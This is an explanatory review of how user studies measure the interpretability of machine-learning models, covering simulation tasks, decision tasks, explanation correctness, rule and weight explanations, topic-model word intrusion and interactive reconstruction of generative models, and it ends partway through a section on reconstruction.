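# User studies as a measure of model interpretability, and whether their results carry over to real use

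## What does a user study of interpretability measure?

In a user study of interpretability, researchers give people a task about a machine-learning model and score how well they do it. The score is an indirect measure of how well they understand the model, which can't be observed directly. Machine-learning researchers run these studies to compare models and explanation methods. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), which studies how people use computer systems, run them to find out whether a tool helps its users.

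User studies of interpretability cover two broad kinds of model. A discriminative model maps an input to a label or a score, such as labeling a card payment "fraud" or "not fraud". A generative model produces data such as images or text, sometimes from a short list of adjustable numbers. In a generative model of handwritten digits, one number might control the slant of the stroke. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) observed in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* that most user studies have dealt with discriminative models.

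Many models of both kinds are too large for anyone to read. One remedy is to build a model small enough to read, such as a short list of rules. The other is to add an explanation, which is information shown with a model or its output to help people understand it. An explanation may highlight the parts of an input that mattered most, show similar examples, state a rule or give reasons in prose. The field that develops these methods is called explainable AI, or XAI.

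Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a person can understand. That definition has no unit of measurement. As Ross and colleagues describe, researchers usually ask instead whether people understand the model well enough for some purpose, then pick a task they presume is relevant to that purpose. Much depends on whether they are right, since a model that a doctor understands well enough to catch a bad diagnosis may still confuse the engineer who has to repair it.

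### The parts of a study

Every user study of interpretability has participants, a task, something to look at, a comparison and a measure. The experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example. It recruited 200 people with university degrees through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each person looked at a series of wavering curves and said whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. A heat map over the curve marked the stretch that determined its class. A peak in that stretch meant class A and a valley meant class B, but participants weren't told this rule. The rest of the curve varied randomly, with peaks and valleys of about the same size, which made the rule hard to find without the heat map.

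Baer and colleagues generated the curves and assigned the classes themselves instead of using a real AI, so they knew exactly which stretch of each curve mattered and could misplace the heat map by a set amount. The heat map covered the right stretch completely for one group and overlapped it by 85, 70 or 55% for the other three. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the supposed AI's class for 20 more without it. The measure was the share of those last 20 predictions that were correct. Average scores were 69.0% with the fully correct heat map and 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% as the overlap decreased.

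Half the curves belonged to each class, so a participant who guessed would score about 50%. A score of 69% is modestly better than guessing, and 52.5% is barely better. The study cannot show how much having a heat map helped, because no group worked without one. Measuring that would require a baseline group that did the same task with no explanation. Some researchers add a placebo, an explanation that looks real but carries no information, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of seeing any explanation.

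Baer and colleagues used a between-subjects design, in which each participant works under only one condition, so what people learn under one condition can't affect their results under another. This design needs more participants because the groups also differ by chance. With about 50 people in each group, Baer and colleagues calculated an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.6 percentage points. In a within-subjects design, each person works under every condition and serves as their own comparison, which takes fewer people. But participants get better with practice or get bored, so researchers vary the order of the conditions between participants, which is called counterbalancing.

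*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) asked people to judge from photographs whether the fat content of each of 24 plates of food exceeded a given percentage. One group had no AI, another saw an AI's recommendation, and a third saw the recommendation with an explanation. For the third group, the explanation was a set of similar plates for half the photographs and a list of recognised ingredients for the other half, in counterbalanced order. A single experiment can therefore test both whether explanations help, by comparing the groups, and which kind helps more, by comparing the two halves of the third group's session.

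### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they do, and most of the field has kept their terms.

*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no human participants. The researcher picks a formal property as a proxy for interpretability and shows that a method scores well on it. If the property is sparsity, for example, a model that uses 5 features counts as more interpretable than one that uses 50. This approach is inexpensive, and it is reasonable if earlier work has shown that people understand sparser models better.

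*Human-grounded* evaluation has people do a simplified task. For example, members of the public might see an input and an explanation and try to work out the model's output. Lay participants cost less than specialists and are much easier to find, and a simple task lets the researcher control things like difficulty and time pressure.

*Application-grounded* evaluation has the intended users do the intended task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with the model's help. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this gave the strongest evidence of success. As a demanding baseline, they proposed measuring how much explanations written by another human help with the same task. Because this kind of evaluation is also the hardest to arrange, they allowed a shortened or partial version of the task, as long as experts from the field still did it.

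They also wanted the levels to inform one another, so that the use of a formal property would be justified by its ability to predict what people can do. The curve experiment checked this for correctness, a functional measure of how closely an explanation reflects what drives the model. Developers often rank explanation methods by it. In Baer and colleagues' data, people's predictions got worse when correctness fell from 100 to 70%, but a further fall to 55% made no meaningful difference, and the comparison between 100 and 85% was inconclusive. A method can therefore rank higher on correctness without helping the people who read its explanations any more.

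### Predicting the model, and deciding with it

Participants in the curve experiment simulated the model. Simulatability is how accurately people can predict a model's output, and Ross and colleagues describe it as the most common way of measuring interpretability. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they work out what change to the input would change the output. Participants in *Rules or Weights?* (2026) did this by altering one attribute of a given case.

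Researchers mark participants' answers against the model's output, even when that output is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study in which people looked at explanations from models that identify birds, notes that a participant can name the bird correctly but fail to predict the model's mistake, or predict the mistake without knowing the bird.

Simulation is convenient for researchers because it works for almost any discriminative model and a computer can score the answers. Other measures take more work. In an experiment cited by Ross and colleagues, Kulesza and colleagues asked people to think aloud while answering questions about a model, transcribed the sessions, and subtracted each person's number of inaccurate statements from their number of accurate ones. This score is closer to what most people mean by understanding, but someone has to classify every statement by hand.

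Predicting a model's output is a proxy task, an artificial task used in place of the one people would really do. A loan officer seldom needs to guess the model's output, since it is on the screen. In a decision task, people make their own judgement with the model's help, and researchers score that judgement. Buçinca and colleagues note that people are instructed to study the AI in a proxy task but can ignore it in a decision task. In their experiments, results on the proxy task did not predict results on the decision task. Ross and colleagues object, however, that success in a decision task does not explicitly correspond to understanding.

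Another, independent distinction is between objective and subjective measures. Objective measures record what participants do, such as their accuracy, their speed or the errors they catch, while subjective measures record what they report, such as trust, preference or a feeling of having understood. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report on a research seminar, separates perceived understanding from actual understanding, and self-reported trust from observed reliance. Reliance is behaviour, and one way to measure it is to let people answer alone, show them the system's answer, and count how often they switch when the two disagree. Self-reports are evidence about attitudes rather than behaviour, but they are still useful because people who dislike a tool may never look at it.

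### An invented example

In an invented example, a bank has a model that labels each loan application "will repay" or "will default". Researchers randomly assign 200 people to two groups of 100. One group sees each application with an explanation that lists the three facts that weighed most in the model's output. The other group sees no explanation. Everyone reads 20 applications and predicts the model's label for each, which stays hidden. Then they get 20 new applications with the label shown, decide whether to lend, and rate how sure they feel from 1 to 7.

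To score the lending decisions, the researchers must know whether each applicant repaid. As Stumpf and colleagues note, nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the researchers use only past loans that the bank granted. The model's label is correct for 15 of the 20 loans used for the lending decisions.

| Measure (average per person) | Without explanation | With explanation | Claim it bears on |
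|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the model's label | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 | People can predict the model better |
| Correct lending decisions | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | People lend better |
| Decisions that follow the model's label | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 | People rely on the model more |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 5.6 | People feel surer |

The explanation produces an uplift of 20 percentage points in prediction and none in lending. The row on reliance shows why. Without the explanation, people followed the model on 12 of the 15 applications it got right and overruled it on 2 of the 5 it got wrong, so they made 14 good decisions. With the explanation, they followed it on 14 of the 15 it got right but also on all 5 it got wrong, so they again made 14 good decisions, though they felt more confident. Following the model every time would have produced 15.

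A researcher who ran only the prediction task could fairly report that the explanation made the model easier to simulate, but could not conclude from this that the explanation improves lending. The confidence ratings would make that conclusion look better supported than it is. Testing whether the model itself helps would require another group that makes decisions without it.

### Two kinds of validity

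Even the claim about prediction assumes that people who predict a model well have understood it. This is a question of construct validity, which is whether a task measures what researchers take it to measure. Baer and colleagues tested the assumption by asking participants, after the last curve, to describe the pattern the AI used. Of the 51 people with fully correct heat maps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly. Only 12 of those 23 named the rule, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have known more than they could put into words, since the shape of a curve is hard to describe. The result therefore doesn't rule out simulation as a measure, but it does make a high score weaker evidence of understanding than it looks.

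Self-reports were a worse measure of understanding. With fully correct heat maps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the two groups with the poorest heat maps, participants' predictions were close to chance, yet 40% and 37% still agreed.

External validity is the extent to which a result holds for people, tasks, settings and models other than those tested. Baer and colleagues deliberately gave up some of it by using artificial curves and a simple rule. This kept participants from relying on what they already knew, but few real models are so simple. Many researchers are less careful about the limits of their results. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) examined 206 peer-reviewed papers with user studies. In 143 of them (69%), the conclusions were not restricted to the people studied, as in "people prefer" where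 the data supported only "participants preferred". Of the 206 papers, 170 gave no reason for their sample size.

### How often researchers test on people

The best-known count comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. They kept the 253 whose title or abstract also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people scored each paper, and the team excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 reported a test with people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30 or 40%.

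The figure is almost certainly too low. The search missed any paper that described its experiment only in the main text. It also required a word such as "user" or "human" shortly before a word such as "experiment", "test", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not on the second list, so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" would not have matched. In *Position*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Suh and colleagues argue that even if they had undercounted tenfold, the share would be only 7%.

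Counts based on reading the papers are higher than 0.7%. For *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues had a language model read 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and about 11% claimed a user study. The share was about 19% at a computer-vision conference and 20% at a language-processing one. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers against their own reading and agreed with 88%, but those answers covered 20 different questions, so the check is little evidence that the model could tell whether a paper had a user study. An earlier review of 300 papers by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five tested with users. For papers at the main AI conferences, an estimate between a tenth and a fifth is more believable than 0.7%. The conference counts exclude HCI venues, where user studies are more common.

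Tests with people vary widely in quality. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted as having a human test, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many of the evaluations only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, yes or no. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of their 607 papers lacked a comparison with a baseline or a placebo explanation. Without such a comparison, the loan study would have produced only the "with explanation" column: 16 of 20, 14 of 20 and a confidence of 5.6.

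## Do simple models and explanations help people predict a model's output?

People predict a model's output better when the model is very small and they can see how it works. For larger models, explanations of single outputs have helped in a few cases, but in most cases researchers could not detect a benefit. Better prediction has not reliably made people better at spotting a model's mistakes. In the largest set of experiments, people who could see how the model worked were often worse at spotting its mistakes.

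### Pricing apartments with a model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They pre-registered all four, recording their hypotheses before collecting data so that they could not adjust them to fit the results.

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model. They saw eight features of each apartment, including its number of bedrooms and bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number (its coefficient) and adds up the results. It used either all eight features or only bathrooms and floor area, and the screen either showed its coefficients (a clear model) or hid them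 (a black box). These choices made four groups, and a fifth group had no model.

The two-feature version priced an apartment at $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000, so an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet came to $840,000. The researchers built the eight-feature version to match it, and the two versions gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for all but one of the test apartments. Because the prices matched this closely, differences between the four groups came from how the model looked.

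In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what price the model would give, saw the model's price, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. The gap between their guess and the model's price is the simulation error. The gap between their own estimate and the model's price shows how closely they followed the model. Following the model helped on the ten ordinary apartments, because it was more accurate than the participants. The last two apartments had odd layouts and the model greatly overpriced them, so a wide gap between a person's own estimate and the model's price suggested that the person had caught the mistake.

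People shown the clear two-feature model predicted its prices best. But transparency alone did not help, since people who saw all eight coefficients predicted the model's prices less accurately than people who saw none. The average errors of the best and worst groups differed by $129,000, on apartments with an average price of $1.2 million. Participants could combine two numbers in their heads, but probably not eight, one of which was a confusing negative coefficient for total rooms.

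Being able to predict the model did not lead people to follow it. For the ordinary apartments, people shown the clear two-feature model gave estimates no closer to the model's prices than people shown the eight-feature black box did. People with a model estimated prices more accurately than people without one, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied the model's prices.

Clear models made people's estimates worse on the odd apartments. The researchers had invented one of these, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, to exploit the model's large coefficient for bathrooms. The model priced it at $1.5 million, and people with clear models stayed closer to this price than people with black boxes did. The clear two-feature group's average estimate was $1.48 million. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000.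 Both versions of the model priced it above $1 million. All four groups departed from the model's price by similar amounts, but people with clear models ended up further from the true price than people with black boxes did, and people with no model came closest.

A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten in case New York's prices had confused people from elsewhere. The main results were the same.

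### Why seeing the workings can hurt

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a different measure of how closely participants followed the model. Participants first estimated all twelve prices alone, then saw the model's prices and revised their estimates. The measure, called weight of advice, is the size of the revision divided by the distance between the first estimate and the model's price. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a model price of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The group averages ran from 0.55 to 0.64, and the clear two-feature group again did not differ significantly from the eight-feature black-box group. This time, people with clear models were no worse at catching the model's mistakes.

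Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons why the harm disappeared. The first is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people made their final estimate with their guess of the model's price still on the screen. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could calculate the model's price had guessed close to $1.5 million. People with a black-box model had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed it would allow for the odd layout, so they started from a better number. The second reason is information overload. The coefficients may have distracted people from the apartment itself in the first two experiments, but in the third, everyone had already studied each apartment before the model appeared.

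The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, left out the step in which people guessed the model's price. Half the participants saw a red message on the odd apartments warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the message, people with the clear model again stayed closer to the inflated prices than people with the black box. With the message, both groups marked the prices down further, and the difference between the groups disappeared.

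The harm remained when there was no guess to anchor on and went away when a line of text pointed people back to the apartment, which supports the attention explanation. Greater trust in the clear model is a less likely cause, because people should then also have followed it more closely on ordinary apartments, and they did not. But nobody recorded where participants looked or what they were thinking, so the overload is an inference from the prices they gave. The researchers suggested interviews and think-aloud sessions to check this.

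If they are right, it makes sense that transparency could help people predict a model but make them worse at catching its mistakes. People can predict the model by attending to its rule, but to catch a mistake they have to look at the case itself and notice something the rule handles badly. People may also pick up a clear model's errors. In a pilot for the third experiment, people saw the model's price for each apartment before moving on to the next, and those with the clear two-feature model soon made first estimates that were closer to the model's prices than other people's were. They had apparently learned its coefficients, presumably including its excessive price for a bathroom.

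### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Two features against eight is a coarse comparison, and a model can be complicated in ways other than having many inputs. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared several kinds of complexity using decision sets, which are lists of independent if-then rules. The rules were about aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they knew about people. In one setting the rules matched an alien's symptoms to drugs, and in the other, occasions, such as a weekend, to foods. The full list of rules stayed on the screen throughout.

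Participants did three tasks, which in the medical setting worked as follows:

- *Simulation:* given the alien's symptoms, name a drug that the rules would recommend.
- *Verification:* given the symptoms and a suggested drug, say whether the drug agrees with the rules.
- *Counterfactual:* say whether replacing one symptom with another would change whether the suggested drug is right.

The researchers varied the size of the model, from 2 to 10 rules and from 2 to 5 terms in each recommendation. They also varied how often the alien's symptoms appeared in the rules, and added between one and five new concepts, which they called cognitive chunks. A chunk is a combination of symptoms that can recur in several rules. It can have its own name and definition, or appear in full each time.

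The researchers recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk and kept only those who got every question right in one of two short practice sets, which excluded more than half. They then dropped six more who took over five minutes on a single question, leaving 367. The results therefore describe people who were already fairly good at logic puzzles.

New concepts slowed participants the most, adding about six seconds each, so going from one concept to five added more than 20 seconds per question. Each extra rule added about one second, or eight to nine seconds between the shortest and longest lists. This effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Repeated symptoms made no clear difference. Participants took longest on the counterfactual questions in most of the experiments, and got them wrong more often than the simulation questions.

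Naming a concept slowed people down by 13 seconds in the medical setting and 8 in the food setting. The team had expected the opposite, according to its technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). The study's predecessor, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), had already found the same pattern. A name makes a rule shorter, but the reader has to look up what it means. Lage and colleagues suggested that people may prefer one long line to two short ones.

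None of these kinds of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and people seem to have handled harder models by taking longer. Recording only accuracy would not have revealed the differences.

The timings can help developers who train models with a penalty for complexity decide what to penalise. Many have penalised overlap between rules, which amounts to penalising repetition, but repetition hardly slowed participants.

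Lage and colleagues suggested that future studies could use simulation alone, which is quicker and cheaper, because the kinds of complexity ranked the same in all three tasks. That is reasonable for the tasks they compared, but in all three, people only had to apply the visible rules to a given case, not judge whether the rules were right. The apartment experiments did test whether people could catch a model's mistakes, and the presentation that was best for simulation was among the worst for that. Lage and colleagues acknowledged that researchers still had to connect these basic tasks to real ones, such as finding errors or deciding whether to trust a model.

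### Explanations of single outputs

When a model is too large to read, developers often explain one output at a time. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether such explanations help people predict what the model will do with other inputs. They used neural networks, models whose many learned numbers mean little to a reader. One task was to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other was to label people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. The researchers compared five kinds of explanation:

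- *LIME* lists the features that mattered most near a given input, with a weight for each.
- *Anchor* gives a short rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output very probably stays the same.
- *Decision Boundary* shows a series of small edits that ends with a different output.
- *Prototype* shows the most similar known example. It comes with its own network, so people in this condition were predicting a slightly different model.
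- *Composite* combines the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some came back for a second test, which made 39 tests and 2,166 predictions in all.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output for it, and an altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version. They did this first without an explanation and then with an explanation of the original output. Both tests measured the change in accuracy from the first round to the second.

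Hase and Bansal never showed students an explanation of the output they had to predict, because many explanations reveal the answer. Their LIME explanations included the model's predicted output. Even without it, a list of words with large positive weights would show that the model had called the review positive. A student could copy the answer and score almost 100% without learning anything about how the model would treat the next review. Hase and Bansal counted three earlier studies that had used the same items for explaining and for testing. Language models raise the same problem, because their written explanations often state the answer.

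The researchers also chose the test items so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. The film-review model was usually right about 81% of the time, so a student who judged every review correctly would match the model on about 81% of ordinary items without knowing anything about it, but on only 50% of the balanced items.

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns sort the results by type of data, and the last two sort the same results by type of test.

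| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant, and both are weak evidence. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, one would be significant on average even if no explanation had any effect. The other 18 results don't show that explanations are useless, because their margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points either way, and the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of five points. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice could account for part of any gain, though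 it can't have added much, since many of the changes were close to zero.

An explanation may not give readers the information they need to predict a model's output when the input changes. In one example, the model labelled as positive a sentence that called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". The output changed to negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and "rich with human events" with "vibrant with devoid events". Anchor's explanation of the original output was the single word "bittersweet". It didn't help with the altered sentence because Anchor's rule only covers sentences that contain that word. Across all the methods, students gave only 7 correct answers out of 13 on this item after seeing explanations.

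Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system produced its output. The researchers found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions. The Composite explanations got some of the best ratings but did not clearly improve students' predictions.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) notes that many earlier simulation studies had negative results, and proposes a more active design. Participants can change the text and see how the model's output and the explanation change. They then try to edit a text so that the model becomes less confident. This is closer to how an engineer investigates a model than studying 16 fixed examples, as Hase and Bansal's students did. Some of those students had found the examples difficult to remember.

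### When the explanation is known to be correct

If an explanation does not help, it may have described the model badly, or people may have been unable to use it. Hase and Bansal could not distinguish these two causes, because nobody knows exactly how well LIME or Anchor describes a given network. Baer and colleagues set the accuracy of their heat maps themselves, so they could.

The heat map stayed on the screen during the test, but it did not give the answer away, which was the mistake that Hase and Bansal warned against. The map showed where the decisive stretch of the curve was but not whether it held a peak or a valley, and the stretch's position was unrelated to the class. Participants still had to look at the curve and know what to look for. An explanation can therefore safely stay in view during a test if it doesn't contain the answer.

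People who saw fully correct heat maps scored 69% on average, but their scores varied widely. Nearly half got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many of the others stayed close to chance. In the two groups with the least accurate maps, nobody scored above 75%. So worse explanations reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than lowering everyone's score a little. Those who learned did so quickly. During practice, the average for the fully correct group was clearly above chance by the seventh curve, while the averages for the other groups never were.

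Earlier experiments on correctness mostly compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones, or compared existing methods that also differed in appearance and complexity. They also mostly used tasks that people could solve on their own. Baer and colleagues varied only the degree of correctness, in a task where participants had little other information to use.

Their results help explain the earlier failures. Even with a perfect explanation of a simple rule, more than half of a group of university graduates did not reach 80%. When the heat map was 30% off target, most of the benefit was gone. If real methods often produce explanations that inaccurate, that would help explain why Hase and Bansal found so little benefit. It is not known whether real explanations are often that inaccurate, because different measures of correctness give different scores for the same explanation.

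The experiment also suggests that ratings are least informative for less accurate explanations, which most need checking. When the heat maps were fully correct, participants' ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with their own accuracy (between 0.28 and 0.43, where 1 is a perfect correlation). With less accurate maps, most of the correlations were close to zero.

### Rules, weights and memory

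People don't always have an explanation in front of them when they need it. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim compared how well people use an explanation they can see with how well they use one they have to remember. The 340 participants, recruited through Prolific, had passed a comprehension check that another 300 people failed. They used six attributes of each item to predict how a neural network would classify wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility.

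One group learned from the rules of a decision tree, a flowchart in which each step compares an attribute with a threshold. Another learned from weights, where the reader multiplies each attribute by its weight and adds up the results. A third group saw a mixture of the two. Unlike the explanations in Hase and Bansal's tests, these described the model's behaviour as a whole. These approximations agreed with the network on 90% of the test items, so a participant who applied one perfectly would have scored 90%.

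People correctly predicted 78.7% of the mushroom outputs and 74.8% of the wine outputs when they could see the tree, and 63.9% of each when they had to remember it. People who had learned from weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. Neither form of explanation was better overall. On the wine data, people who remembered weights were right more often than people who remembered the tree (72.3% against 63.9%). On the mushroom data, people who could see the tree did better than people who could see the weights (78.7% against 65.6%). The wine data suited a weighted sum, while the mushroom data had less regular patterns that a tree captured better. Every group saw explanations in some trials, so these figures compare reading an explanation with remembering it and don't measure how much better people predict with an explanation than without one.

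This may help explain why earlier comparisons disagreed. Hase and Bansal found some benefit from LIME, which gives weights, but could not confirm any from Anchor, which gives rules. Other researchers, however, reported advantages for rules. Both results could be right for the data and tasks studied.

The team had first asked 24 students to think aloud during the same kinds of task. Some students who saw weights did rough sums. Others ignored the exact numbers and remembered only the direction of each effect, such as height counting towards one answer and width against it, then judged by eye whether the height was large. That is easy to remember once the explanation is gone. A tree is harder to use from memory, because the reader has to recall the right attribute and threshold at each step. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72.

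The researchers then built these strategies into a computer model of a participant. Its memories fade unless it uses them often or has used them recently. It chooses among strategies by a simple trade-off:

value of a strategy = chance of a correct answer − (cost of time × expected time)

When the program adds up weights, it measures how clear a case is by how far the attributes agree, dividing the size of the total by the sum of the contributions' sizes, ignoring signs. Contributions of +5, +3 and −2 give 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6, which is fairly clear. Contributions of +5, −4 and −2 nearly cancel, giving 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.09, so the program decides slowly and often wrongly.

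In the forward task, the program's accuracy across the 12 conditions closely matched the participants' (correlation 0.91). But the researchers had tuned the program to each participant's answers, so the match shows that these strategies could have produced the results, not that the program can predict how new people will do. The researchers recommend using the program to form hypotheses before a study with real users.

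The program's results offer a reason why the same form of explanation works better for some data. On the wine data, the program did better when it judged weights by eye (73.3% correct) than when it used mental arithmetic (48.1%), because the wine attributes involved larger numbers. On the mushroom data, it did better with arithmetic (62.7% against 52.8%). A designer who knows this could teach users the better strategy instead of changing the explanation.

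In the counterfactual task, participants changed the network's output for wine in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules. For mushrooms, there was no significant difference between weights and rules. These scores can't be compared with a 50% chance level, because participants chose among many possible changes rather than two answers. The scores also partly reflect faults in the explanations. A participant could read the tree correctly and move an attribute just past its threshold, but still fail because the network's boundary was somewhere else. The study's analysis suggests that this happened often, especially with the rules for wine.

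### What a simulation score leaves out

In the apartment experiments, a participant who guessed that the model would price the three-bathroom apartment at $1.5 million predicted its output perfectly. If they then gave $1.5 million as their own estimate, the model had also misled them. A correct guess about the model's price doesn't show whether a participant will adopt that price as their own. Buçinca and colleagues also found that success on a proxy task doesn't predict whether people will decide better with the model's help.

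People who reject a bad output may not know what went wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues counted a mistake as caught if the participant's price was far from the model's, and they pointed out that participants could do this without knowing why the model was wrong. To fix the model, someone would have to recognise that it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment.

In Baer and colleagues' study, some participants predicted well while describing the wrong rule, and others described the right rule but predicted poorly. In the group whose heat maps were 85% correct, 17 people named the right feature, but only 8 of them predicted at least 80% of the outputs correctly. The researchers were judging short written answers, so a few people may have mentioned peaks without fully understanding their role. Others may have known what to look for but been unable to find it when the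 heat map was slightly out of place.

The choice of test items also affects what a score means. The model was wrong on half of Hase and Bansal's balanced items, so knowing the right answer did not help people predict its output. This makes the items good for measuring what people have learned about the model. But the model was wrong on only about a fifth of film reviews in general, so a student who scored 63% on the test might predict its output correctly considerably more often in ordinary use, just by judging the reviews well.

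## How can people's understanding of a generative model be measured?

People can guess whether a model will answer "fraud" or "not fraud", but they can't predict every pixel of a generative model's picture. Some researchers therefore ask people whether the parts of the model make sense, and others have people operate the model and measure how well they control it.

### Finding the word that does not belong

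The first well-known test dealt with topic models, which summarise large collections of documents. Each topic gives every word a probability, and the model describes each document as a mixture of topics. One topic from *New York Times* articles gave high probabilities to "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting". No official list of topics exists to check these against. Before this test, researchers usually printed a few example topics and compared models by statistical fit.

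In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) devised a task called word intrusion. They took a topic's five most probable words, added an intruder that was improbable in that topic but common in another, and shuffled the six. Most people shown "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow" pick out "apple", but they can only guess when shown "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire". The score is the share of people who pick the intruder. In one poor topic, seven of eight people instead chose "taxis", which was one of the topic's own top words, alongside "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican".

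In a second task, topic intrusion, people saw a document's title and opening sentences with four topics, and picked the topic that did not belong. Chang and colleagues ran both tasks on Mechanical Turk with three kinds of topic model. They fitted each kind to newspaper articles and to Wikipedia, with 50, 100 and 150 topics. To measure statistical fit, they held back a fifth of the documents and calculated the probability each model assigned to the words in them.

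The correlated topic model usually fitted best but did worst in the tests with people. Word-intrusion scores also tended to fall as fit improved. The pattern was weaker for topic intrusion, where scores for the other two kinds of model hardly changed with the number of topics. Part of the result may come from the test itself. The correlated model allows for topics that tend to occur together, so the intruder may come from a closely related topic and be harder to spot, even if the original topic is coherent. Still, the experiment gave researchers good reason not to assume that a better-fitting model is easier to understand.

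Word intrusion tests whether a topic is coherent, but not whether people know what changing one of the model's numbers would do. For a model that makes images, they often need to know this.

### Dials and disentanglement

Many generative models produce their output from a short list of numbers called a representation, written z. A fixed function g turns z into an output x, so x = g(z). Each number in z is a latent dimension. "Latent" means that the training process produced the dimension from the data and nobody specified it in advance. Ross and colleagues, whose experiments are the fullest attempt to measure how well people understand such models, called the dimensions "dials" when talking to participants.

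A representation is disentangled if each dial controls one of the factors that generated the data. For pictures of a single shape, one dial might set its size and another its horizontal position. In an entangled representation, turning one dial might make the shape larger, rotate it and move it to the left. Researchers had developed several formulas that measure disentanglement by comparing the dials with the true factors. These formulas only work if someone knows the true factors, which generally requires artificial data. Ross and colleagues knew of no earlier work comparing these formulas with what people find understandable.

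The team's simplest model was an autoencoder, which learns to compress each example into a few numbers and rebuild the example from them. Its training does nothing to make those numbers easy to interpret. A variational autoencoder adds a penalty that keeps the numbers close to a simple statistical distribution, and many researchers believe this makes them easier to interpret. For the artificial data, the team also made "ground-truth" models, in which the numbers were the true factors behind the data.

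### Rebuilding a target

The task that Ross and colleagues proposed is called interactive reconstruction. Each question works as follows:

1. The computer draws two sets of dial settings at random, z and z'. The first gives the starting output, x = g(z), and the second gives the target, x' = g(z').
2. The participant sees both outputs, along with a percentage that shows how closely they agree.
3. The participant turns the dials, which changes z, and the output changes immediately.
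4. The question ends when the distance between x and x' is no greater than a threshold, ε. Someone who has tried for a set time without success may skip the question.

A solution always exists because the model produced the target picture, so a failure can't mean that the model was unable to make it.

One of the data sets, Sinelines, consists of curves that combine a straight line and a wave. Each curve has 64 points, and the height at time t is:

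x(t) = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

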